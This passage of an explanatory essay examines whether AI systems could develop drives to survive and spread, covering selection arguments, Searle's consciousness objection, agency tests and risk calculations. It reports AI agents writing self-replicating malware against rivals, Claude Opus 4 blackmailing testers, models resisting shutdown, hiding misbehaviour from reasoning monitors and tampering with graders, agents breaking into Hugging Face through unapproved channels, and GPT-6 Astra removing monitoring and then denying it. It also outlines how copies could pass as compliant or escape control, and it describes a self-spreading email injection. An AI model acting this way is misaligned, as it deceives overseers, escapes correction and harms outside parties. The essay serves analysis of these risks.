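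The agents soon took each other's work for deliberate obstruction. They locked each other out of accounts, disguised their own programs as harmless ones, and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' programs. Anthropic describes some of this code, which nobody had asked for, as self-replicating malware.

But only the malware multiplied, and the number of agents stayed at three. The code didn't contain the weights of the model that wrote it, so it couldn't reason or write a new program when a rival blocked it. An agent that releases self-copying code has made a replicator without reproducing itself, as Robert Morris did when he released a worm that made thousands of copies of itself.

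How the conflicts ended also suggests that the agents put their assignments ahead of their own survival. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in. In several runs they held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unresolved. These figures don't measure how often an agent wrote code that copied itself.

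The test does show that an agent may create a self-replicating program unasked, as a weapon, when an ordinary job brings it into conflict with others. Such a program could cause serious damage even if the agent has no interest in copying itself. Investigators who find self-copying code outside the laboratory might also wrongly conclude that an AI was trying to reproduce.

There is good evidence that current models can, when told to, copy an open-weight model to a poorly defended machine and start it there. There is much weaker evidence that a model can get past ordinary defences, cover its own costs and keep running for months. The evidence for a drive to reproduce consists of scattered cases of copying to protect a task or a set of values, all of which can be explained without assuming that copying was a final goal. But a person can also supply such a drive, as in Palisade's chain, where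 someone wrote it into an instruction that every copy passed on.

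## Will selection favour AI systems that persist and spread?

In Palisade's chain, a person supplied the drive to reproduce. Animals acquired theirs through natural selection. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI systems never went through this process, so we have no reason to expect them to have a survival instinct. They compared intelligence to horns and sharp claws, which can help an animal survive or dominate others but don't make it want to. They concluded that people can use a machine's intelligence for whatever goals they choose.

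Zador and LeCun also pointed out that intelligence and dominance often do not occur together in animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males, which are presumably no more intelligent, often fight over mates.

The argument shows that a machine can be intelligent without a survival instinct. A machine might still come to protect itself for another reason, such as needing to keep running to finish a job. The argument also assumes that AI systems don't evolve, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks they already do.

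### Competition between companies and armies

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet the usual conditions for natural selection: they differ from each other, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more widely than others. New systems can resemble old ones without literal reproduction, because a company that trains a model from scratch may still reuse the data and design of a successful one. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and insecure, and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as Chrome, the rival that had won.

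Companies and armies do much of the selecting among AI systems, under pressure from their competitors. In a scenario that Hendrycks calls speculative, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The agents with the weaker rule have more options and generally perform better, so they spread. Companies also remove human checks to save time, and give agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. An agent that protected itself would do well here. It might convince its overseers that an off switch was a needless liability, or become so essential to a power grid that nobody dared to use the switch. Hendrycks concludes that a few careful developers couldn't prevent this, because less scrupulous agents would outcompete theirs.

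Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" when it helps the AI's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, also applies the term to AIs that help people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

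If "selfish" is used this broadly, selection will favour selfish AIs almost by definition, since it favours whatever spreads. But then we learn little about survival drives. A translation program that puts translators out of work could count as selfish even though it does nothing to stop someone from closing it.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for selection, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they exclude or kill dogs that attack people. After many generations, most breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, but people choose which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5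 by competing with other models in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Domestication can also be incomplete. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version for general readers, Boudry (2025) notes that cattle still kick when distressed, after thousands of years of breeding. Cattle inherited their instinct for self-preservation from wild ancestors. AI models have no such ancestors, but they may have picked up something similar from human writing.

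Hendrycks's point about competition needs a separate answer, because a company might release a dangerous system that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make a technology safer if customers want safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But airline passengers hear about crashes, whereas a company that uses an AI agent might never learn that the agent had hidden a mistake. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand.

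They agree with Hendrycks that selection would become dangerous under certain conditions:

- AI systems copy themselves without human control.
- The copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit.
- They compete for resources such as computing power and money, and the winners leave more copies.
- This continues for many generations.

Selection could come to favour AI systems that persist and spread by accident, or because someone set it up deliberately. Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled jungle where robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to build their offspring. They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. This would no longer be Darwinian evolution, but it wouldn't necessarily be safe.

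### How fast a variant can spread

Suppose that one variant makes up 1% of all the copies of an AI system and leaves 10% more copies per round than the rest. At the start there are 99 other copies for each copy of the variant. Each round improves the ratio by a factor of 1.1, so the variant reaches half the population after *n* rounds, where

1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

Suppose people also discard a fifth of the variant's copies each round and leave the others alone. The factor becomes 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the variant dwindles.

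| Round | Variant's share if people do nothing | If they discard a twentieth of its copies | If they discard a fifth of its copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 24 | 9% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 48 | 49% | 8% | 0.002% |
| 96 | 99% | 41% | Practically none |

People would have to recognise the variant's copies and discard more than one in eleven of them in each round to shrink its share. If they discarded a fifth of all copies at random, its share would still grow as fast as in the first column, because the others would lose the same proportion. The outcome therefore depends on who decides what gets copied and whether they can tell the copies apart.

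How long selection takes also depends on the length of a round. If a round is a new model release every three months, 48 rounds take twelve years. If programs copy themselves every hour, 48 rounds take two days.

Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a wish for self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true of an instinct that evolution has to build from nothing, but the 48 rounds are how long an existing trait takes to spread. Some language models already interfere with shutdown more than others do, so selection would have variation to act on from the start.

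### When stricter control backfires

People make mistakes about which systems to discard, and a system that only looks harmless can benefit. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model of both problems. "Self-directed" copies in the model use all their resources to replicate, while "compliant" copies give up 10% of their growth to help people. A penalty cuts the growth of any copy people judge to be self-directed, and people misjudge 10% of the copies they evaluate. Some self-directed copies give up 15% of their growth to pass as compliant, and others give up 20% to replicate outside human control. The penalty never affects either of these types.

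The table shows how many offspring each type leaves, compared with a copy with no costs or penalties. The highest number in each row is in bold.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Passes as compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

With these numbers, truly compliant copies grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, selfish copies grow faster. Above it, the penalty slows the compliant copies that people misjudge so much that copies that only appear compliant grow faster. If people never misjudged a copy, compliant copies would keep 90% of their growth at any penalty and the upper limit would disappear, so better evaluation would help more than harsher punishment.

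Boudry and Friederich had considered a related objection, that a clever AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They replied that an AI would have to be selfish already to want to hide it. But the copies in this model spread without any such motive, because people can't distinguish them from compliant ones. Ofria's programs spread in much the same way, by not copying themselves during his test.

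Lo and Zhao also found that selection can favour helpfulness without penalties. Copies that share the same weights or servers can all fail at once, and people may restore those that have been useful to them. Suppose that failures occur in 5% of generations, that helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, and that people restore only helpful copies. The lineage that grows fastest over time is then one whose copies help half the time. A lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. This partly supports Samuel Butler's remark in an 1863 letter, quoted by Lo and Zhao, that machines would probably treat people kindly because the machines depended on them.

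But the advantage of helping shrinks as AI systems become able to restore themselves, and it disappears if people restore helpful and selfish copies alike. If helping reduces growth by 5% and brings nothing in return, the ratio of helpful to selfish copies falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao chose these figures for illustration and present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

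### Where selection could act now

| Place | What varies | What later versions inherit | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's attempts at a task | Changes to the weights | Whatever earns a high score |
| Release decisions | Candidate models | Weights, data and training methods | Usefulness, low cost and acceptable test results |
| Users' attachment | A model's manner and personality | The same model, or a successor with a similar style | Being pleasant company |
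| Texts that people or models pass on | Wording | The text itself | Wordings that readers copy |

Ordinary training adjusts a single model and doesn't make copies compete to survive, so it can favour a behaviour without favouring models that persist. In his essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Training, however, can reward a model for deceiving its grader. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

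Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, so this wasn't selection. But if a developer trained a model on scores obtained by tampering, the training would favour tampering.

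The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, comes closer to breeding. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version on programming problems. It makes more new versions of the agents that score well. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in April 2026 that techniques like this were moving towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry replied that people had chosen the programming tests and so still decided which agents reproduced.

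Boudry is right about who sets the tests, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers can observe only what a complex system does and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry points out that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. But a company may run a million copies of a model it has misjudged, so its mistake could do far more harm than a breeder's mistake about one puppy.

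Developers' choices about which models to release are a powerful form of selection, because a popular model may run in enormous numbers of copies while a cancelled one runs in none. Even if AI systems come to design their successors, people will decide, at least initially, which lines of AI systems receive computing power, according to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026).

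Recent experience suggests that these choices can work against self-preservation. After Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in tests, Anthropic changed how it trained its models, and its later models did not blackmail anyone in the original test. Boudry says AI companies invariably respond to such behaviour by training against it. But a company selects for good test results, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Customers don't always reward caution either. Boudry mentions that some chatbots became so careful that users complained they were boring.

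Müller and colleagues also object that farmers select animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which have little effect on how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But playing better chess doesn't help a program escape, whereas a better programming agent may also be better at breaking into computers.

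*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness gives AI systems a tendency to submit and flatter, the opposite of a drive to dominate. It warns instead that chatbots may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. Flattery can also help a model last. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model. The company restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

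GPT-4o didn't need a survival drive to stay in use longer, because its users campaigned to keep it. But suppose a model told its users it was afraid of being switched off, and they defended it more fiercely as a result. Companies might then keep that model longer and imitate its style. Hendrycks anticipated something like this when he wrote that AIs might take on human traits that appeal to our compassion. The GPT-4o case shows that users' attachment can prolong a model's use, but not that pleas for survival have spread this way.

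Chain letters show that a text can spread because of its wording. AI assistants can also read texts and act on them. For example, someone could send an email that tells any AI assistant reading it to copy the instruction into its replies. If assistants obeyed and sometimes changed the wording, the versions that more assistants obeyed would become more common. People also exchange templates, which are files of instructions for AI agents. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues as saying that copying and changing templates takes few resources, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones spread.

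Gemini 3.1 Pro's post asking readers to copy its memory files was a text of this kind. But it wasn't an example of evolution, because no other versions competed with it. Selection among texts could also affect models indirectly. People retell stories about computers that fight for their lives because such stories are exciting, and models may then learn to imitate them.

People make the final choice in most of these cases, but they often don't intend the result. Boudry compares this to crops and dogs, which thousands of breeders shaped without a common plan and often without realising it. He thinks a variety of selectors makes it less likely that AI systems will all develop the same selfish traits. This is plausible if the selectors' preferences differ, but if most users prefer flattery, thousands of independent choices will still favour systems that flatter.

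### If people lose control of copying

Müller and colleagues cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments as signs that uncontrolled evolution could begin soon, but acknowledge that the abilities shown in those experiments didn't arise through evolution. Exact copies of a model's weights also don't vary, though an agent could introduce variation by rewriting the instructions it passes on or by training its copies further.

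Müller and colleagues argue that trying to remove such a population could make it harder to control. They compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. In the earlier calculation, discarding a fifth of a variant's copies made it shrink by 12% per round. Suppose a new form of the variant hides from people completely but makes 3% fewer copies. Its factor is then 1.1 × 0.97, or about 1.07, and it could grow from 1% to half the population in about 71 rounds.

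Boudry agrees that AI systems that reproduced in the wild would be very hard to eliminate, and he supports a ban on releasing them. But he doesn't expect them to destroy humanity. He says defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites is less reassuring if the AI doesn't need its host. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that depend entirely on people can't wipe out humanity, because their own numbers fall as the human population declines, but this limit doesn't apply to systems that can restore themselves.

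A ban would need a test to determine which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds because the distinction between controlled breeding and open evolution is hard to apply on its own. One possible measure is the share of new copies that start without a person's decision. Most chatbots today would score close to zero, while Palisade's chain would score close to 100% after its first copy.

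## Are such drives goals or mere mechanism, and which is dangerous?

A regulator could count the copies that no person decided to start, whether or not any of them wants to multiply. The philosopher John Searle thought the question of wanting came first. In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (The New York Review of Books, October 2014), he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and rejected its warning, arguing that computers can't turn on us because they have no desires.

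### Searle's argument

Searle's argument has three premises:

1. To set out to destroy people, a computer would need a real motive.
2. Only a conscious being can have a real motive.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.

Searle had defended the claim about consciousness in 1980 with his "Chinese room". Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that matches Chinese questions to suitable answers. People outside might think they were writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person inside doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle held that a computer is in the same position. He also thought that computation depends on an observer. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know”* gives his example of a machine that adds 2 and 2, whose output of 4 has no significance until a person interprets it.

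That may be true of a number on a screen, but many outputs have physical effects. A car's anti-lock system calculates when to ease the brakes, and the wheels keep turning whether or not anyone can read its numbers.

Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. Levine explains in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that Searle thought computers endanger us only through misuse, as fire and nuclear reactions do. Searle and Bostrom therefore disagree about harm that nobody intended.

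Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument but still rejects Searle's conclusion. Searle had conceded that a computer might in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain something that functioned as a desire, even if it felt nothing. Häggström calls this a "z-desire", after philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no experience. The duplicate could come to z-want anything a person can come to want, such as a football team's victory or the end of humanity.

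His more ordinary example is a chess program that adjusts itself by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may begin to move both rooks to the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. The program only z-wants the rooks there, but that doesn't help its opponent.

The chess example shows that programs can acquire new aims without feeling anything, so a lack of feeling would not prevent a machine from forming a plan against humanity. But the example isn't enough to support Häggström's argument about a robot uprising. People supplied the rules and the aim of the game, so it doesn't show that a machine is likely to form such a plan.

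Russell gave a similar answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that AI would be a tool and not a threat because nobody could yet make it malevolent. In MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), Russell says the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He adds that if a goal depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extremes. For example, a self-driving taxi whose goal counted only arrival time would drive as fast as it could, endangering pedestrians even if nobody had made it malevolent.

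Hibbard's (2014) *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* also used self-driving cars as an example. Google had worked hard to make its cars safe because of what they might do, regardless of what they felt.

A speeding taxi is just as dangerous whether or not we call it an uprising. Searle could reply that it isn't one, and he is right by definition if an uprising requires a conscious motive.

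### What a living thing can lose

Peter Marshall has a different reason for doubting that machines want to survive. In his September 2026 essay for The Conversation, which Digi24 translated, he answers the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari told The Economist that survival is practically the first thing any developing entity learns, and elsewhere called it the most basic goal of any agent.

Marshall argues that a rabbit preserves itself all the time, not only when a fox appears, by breathing, digesting, controlling its temperature, repairing tissue and fighting infection. For Marshall, staying alive is this activity, rather than a result of it. By contrast, the models in the shutdown tests moved or renamed a script, changed its permissions or replaced it with something harmless, then went on with their maths and did nothing further to keep themselves running. Harari himself admitted that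 it is unclear what death would mean for an AI.

Harari's claim is too general even for animals, since Pacific salmon swim upstream to breed and then die. But Marshall's contrast fits current systems better than all possible ones. An agent might earn money, rent servers, replace those that failed and repair its own software. Unlike a rabbit, which grows its own gut, it still wouldn't make its own hardware, but its self-preservation would involve more than one change to a script.

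The philosopher Hans Jonas had made much the same contrast in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Big Think's *Why organisms are more than machines* describes his thought experiment about a God who knows only physics and follows every particle in the universe. This God would see particles come together for a while as rocks, stars or animals, and then drift apart. Jonas asked whether such a God could tell which of these collections were alive.

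Jonas thought that animals have purposes of their own because they must keep replacing their matter or die, whereas a rock remains the same rock by keeping the same matter. He was arguing partly against Wiener and two colleagues, who had written in 1943 that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose. Jonas replied that such a machine exists whether it is running or at rest, but an animal has to keep going to exist.

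Di Paolo, whose vulnerable robot would put off work to avoid overheating, built on Jonas's idea. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), he argued that self-production alone isn't enough for a system to find one situation better than another, because a cell either keeps producing itself or stops, with nothing in between. To have something like a preference, the cell must also detect that it is nearing the point where it would stop producing itself, and act before it gets there. Machines that keep their batteries charged do this for one quantity, but they don't produce themselves.

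Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, applied a similar idea to the danger from AI. In *Robot says*, she writes that computers' inability to have needs or desires, rather than a lack of intelligence, prevents an all-powerful AI.

This step from need to danger is the weak part of the argument. A torpedo is as dangerous to a ship's crew as it would be if it had something at stake. Jonas may be right that it doesn't, because it loses nothing if it misses. We can't judge whether a machine can harm us from an account of what it can lose, though such an account may help us decide whether we can harm it.

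### Goals as predictions

Dennett distinguished three ways an observer can predict what something will do. The observer can use physics, as when predicting where a dropped stone will land, or knowledge of the thing's design, as when predicting that an alarm clock will ring at seven. The third way, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to assume that the thing has beliefs and goals and will do what makes sense given both.

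A chess program shows why the method is useful. Few players could predict its next move from its circuits or code, but they can do quite well by assuming it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett also considered a lectern. Someone could say that it wants to stay in the middle of the lecture hall and believes it is already there, but this predicts nothing we couldn't predict from knowing that it is heavy furniture.

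For Dennett, to have goals is to be a system that this method predicts reliably. Searle would say that the chess program then has only "as if" goals. Their disagreement doesn't change the predictions, which we can compare with a system's behaviour to decide which goal to attribute. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown once it had handed in its maths, which we would predict if it wanted to finish its task but not if it wanted to survive.

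But how useful the method is depends partly on who is predicting. A child may best predict what a robot vacuum will do by assuming that it wants its charger. The vacuum's engineer can predict the same behaviour from its low-battery rule, and will also know what happens if the charger is missing. A test of the system itself would depend less on what the observer knows.

### Would it have acted differently?

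Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed such a test in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would have acted differently if its actions had had different effects. In one of their examples, a mouse goes left or right to reach some cheese, but the floor may be icy and make it slide the wrong way. If sliding became more likely than not, a mouse that knew this would head away from the cheese to reach it. A ball rolling towards the cheese would not adjust its direction in this way.

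Anyone can apply the idea informally by changing what an action leads to, giving the system a chance to find out, and seeing whether it still acts the same way. Here is what we would expect from the kinds of system in the earlier experiments:

| System | Changed effect | Expected behaviour | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus that hides from scanners | Hiding now alerts the owner | It hides as before | No |
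| Robot vacuum with a fixed rule | Docking now drains the battery | It docks as before | No |
| Robot that learns where to charge | Docking now drains the battery | It docks at first, then looks elsewhere | Yes, if it has time to learn |
| Ofria's evolving programs | Halting in the test now leads to deletion | Each program halts as before, but later generations may not | A single program is not; the lineage might be |
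| Language-model agent | The tool it was using no longer works | It usually tries another tool | Usually, though it depends on the situation |

The answer for the virus changes if we count the virus and its writer as one system. A writer who learned that hiding attracted attention would write a different virus, so the two together pass the test. Robert Morris and his worm might have passed it too.

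Whether the learning robot passes the test depends on when docking starts to drain its battery. If this happens after the robot has stopped learning, it will fail, but if it happens before training, the same design will learn another habit and pass. Most language models have the same problem, because training changes their weights and ordinary use doesn't. They can still respond to new information in a conversation, but they may lose it when the conversation ends.

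An evolving lineage is a harder case. When Ofria changed his test, the population evolved to pass it, although no single program changed its behavior. The lineage has no place where it stores a plan, and it "learns" only because some of its members die. Calling it an agent may be only a figure of speech, like the "selfish" in Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene", which Fair Observer's *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* describes as a metaphor. The test can't settle whether a response spread over generations should count as one system acting differently.

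With a language model, it is also unclear which system we are testing. The same weights can produce a cautious assistant in one conversation and a ruthless character in another, and each might pursue a different goal with some skill. A model may adapt in most trials and repeat a useless action in the rest. A researcher could report how often it adapts, but would still have to choose a cut-off for calling it an agent.

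Kenton and colleagues' method can also separate final goals from instrumental ones. The researcher cuts the link between something the system seems to pursue and everything that normally follows from it, then checks whether the system still responds to it. To test whether survival is a final goal, a researcher could arrange for the model's work to go equally well whether or not the model kept running, and make sure the model knew this. If the model still resisted shutdown, the work could not be the reason, but the researcher would still have to rule out other goals that survival might serve.

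Passing the basic test doesn't make a system dangerous, since a thermostat that learned a household's habits could pass it. A computer virus that fails the test can still wipe a disk.

### A worm, a break-in and a system that adapts

The WannaCry worm did widespread damage in May 2017 without having any goals of its own, though its makers may have wanted the ransom. It encrypted the files on infected computers and displayed a demand for payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, and the health service estimated that it caused more than 19,000 appointments to be cancelled.

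The worm was also easy to stop. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and shut down if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address on the first day. This did not recover the encrypted files, but most copies stopped spreading, and the worm had no way to remove the check.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents began during a test of how well the agents could attack computer systems. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents in the test had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved.

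METR judged that the agents seemed to be mainly interested in how the test's scoring program worked, rather than in stealing the answers. That interest doesn't require a survival drive. METR's judgement doesn't rule out other motives, and the agents' stated reasons may not match what caused their behaviour. But people at Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in whatever the motive was.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it then moved to contain them. OpenAI controlled the computers that ran the models, but it didn't know for a week after the attack that its agents needed to be contained.

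An agent with a long project might keep copies of itself on several companies' computers and work around each attempt to stop it. If an operator deleted one copy, another would restore it, and if a network blocked its messages, the agent would find another route. It might do all this only to complete the project, or it might value its own existence, and the operators might be unable to tell which.

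No known system can do all of this, but incidents from 2026 show parts of it. Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?* describes OpenAI research agents that used a software service as a message board to get around restrictions. After OpenAI accidentally erased the board, the agents built another. The article also reports that GPT-6 Astra removed monitoring it had been told not to disable, then denied doing so, although it had acknowledged the removal in its recorded reasoning. Neither behaviour requires a wish to survive, but both would make a system harder to stop.

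| | WannaCry | Agents in the Hugging Face attack | Hypothetical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Very wide, but only machines with a particular flaw | A test environment and at least one outside company | Any system it can learn to enter |
| Adaptability | None without a programmer | High while pursuing the task | High, including against attempts to stop it |
| Ease of stopping | Easy once someone found the check | Possible for OpenAI once it knew, because it ran the models | Hard, because people would have to find every copy and one method might not work twice |

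Even when people can stop a system, doing so may cause too much damage. At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November 2026, Russell described an AI that takes over the internet to prevent people from switching it off, so they can regain control only by shutting down the internet. He thought this would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and that thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed. He attributed the AI's behaviour to an instinct for self-preservation, but people would face the same choice if it were protecting a project.

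### Does competence make a goal dangerous?

A common reply to Searle and Marshall is that a system's competence makes its goal dangerous, whether or not the system feels anything. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose people repeatedly try to stop a system, with a 50% chance of success each time. Another system learns from each failed attempt, which halves the next attempt's chance of success, so the chance falls from 50% to 25%, then 12.5%, and so on.

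| Attempts so far | Chance that a fixed system is still running | Chance that a learning system is still running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 13% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 29% |

People will almost certainly stop the fixed system eventually, but the learning system has about a 29% chance of running forever, however many times they try to stop it. These odds don't depend on whether the system has feelings or why it resists. People also learn, and if they improved as fast as the system did, each attempt would keep its 50% chance and the two columns would be the same.

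But the danger in the three cases depends as much on the system's access to the world and what its goal leaves out as on its competence. WannaCry had almost no competence, yet it did more damage than many clever programs because so many computers shared a flaw. The best chess programs are extremely competent but harmless, because they can affect only the board. The taxi whose goal includes only arrival time becomes more dangerous with a more powerful engine, but adding a speed limit to its goal would remove much of that danger.

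The kind of goal also affects when a system would stop causing harm. If the agents in the Hugging Face attack mainly wanted to understand the scoring program, a full explanation of it might have removed their reason to attack. A system that protects itself only to finish a project may also stop once the project is complete, but one that values its own existence would not. Knowing whether a goal is final or instrumental therefore helps little in predicting how much damage a system could do in an afternoon, but it helps quite a lot in judging which remedies might work.

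Feeling could still matter indirectly. A frightened animal often fights harder than a calm one, and a machine with something like fear might do the same. But people could observe that extra effort and guard against it without knowing whether the fear was real.

### What the mechanical view gets right

Searle and Marshall are right that behaviour like ours need not have causes like ours. People who assume that a model is afraid of death may look for the wrong remedy. In the shutdown tests, clearer instructions often ended the resistance, which would be surprising if a fear of death had caused it. Marshall accepts that resistance to shutdown can be dangerous even though it doesn't show a desire to survive.

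Levine's comparison with fire also helps decide who is responsible. A fire has no motives, and we ask who lit it and who left the door open. After the Hugging Face attack, people could ask similar questions about how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents. Those questions would remain even if the agents had real desires.

The mechanical view matters more for what people owe a machine than for how dangerous it is. Ciaunica imagines that limited resources force a choice between keeping an AI running as it begs not to be switched off and saving a silent premature baby. If the AI is only a mimic, as she argues, its pleas should count for nothing against the baby's life. Someone who is unsure whether the AI has feelings may find the choice harder, but could still agree that eloquence is a poor guide to who can suffer.

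Even if an AI had a right to exist, switching it off might not violate that right. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider how American law might treat future AI systems that counted as persons. They distinguish permanent deletion from suspension, which saves the system's weights and state so that it can resume later. Deletion might be legally difficult, but they conclude that suspension would be permissible in almost every situation where safety required it. They don't argue that anyone should build such systems.

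Software can be suspended because it differs from a rabbit in the way Marshall describes. Belrose (2026), a former researcher on the inner workings of AI, argues in *AIs are not people* that AI can never be conscious, partly because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly, whereas an organism cannot be paused or backed up. Whether or not this difference rules out consciousness, it makes switching off a model by mistake much less serious than killing an animal by mistake. It also means that switching off one copy may achieve very little if another is running elsewhere.
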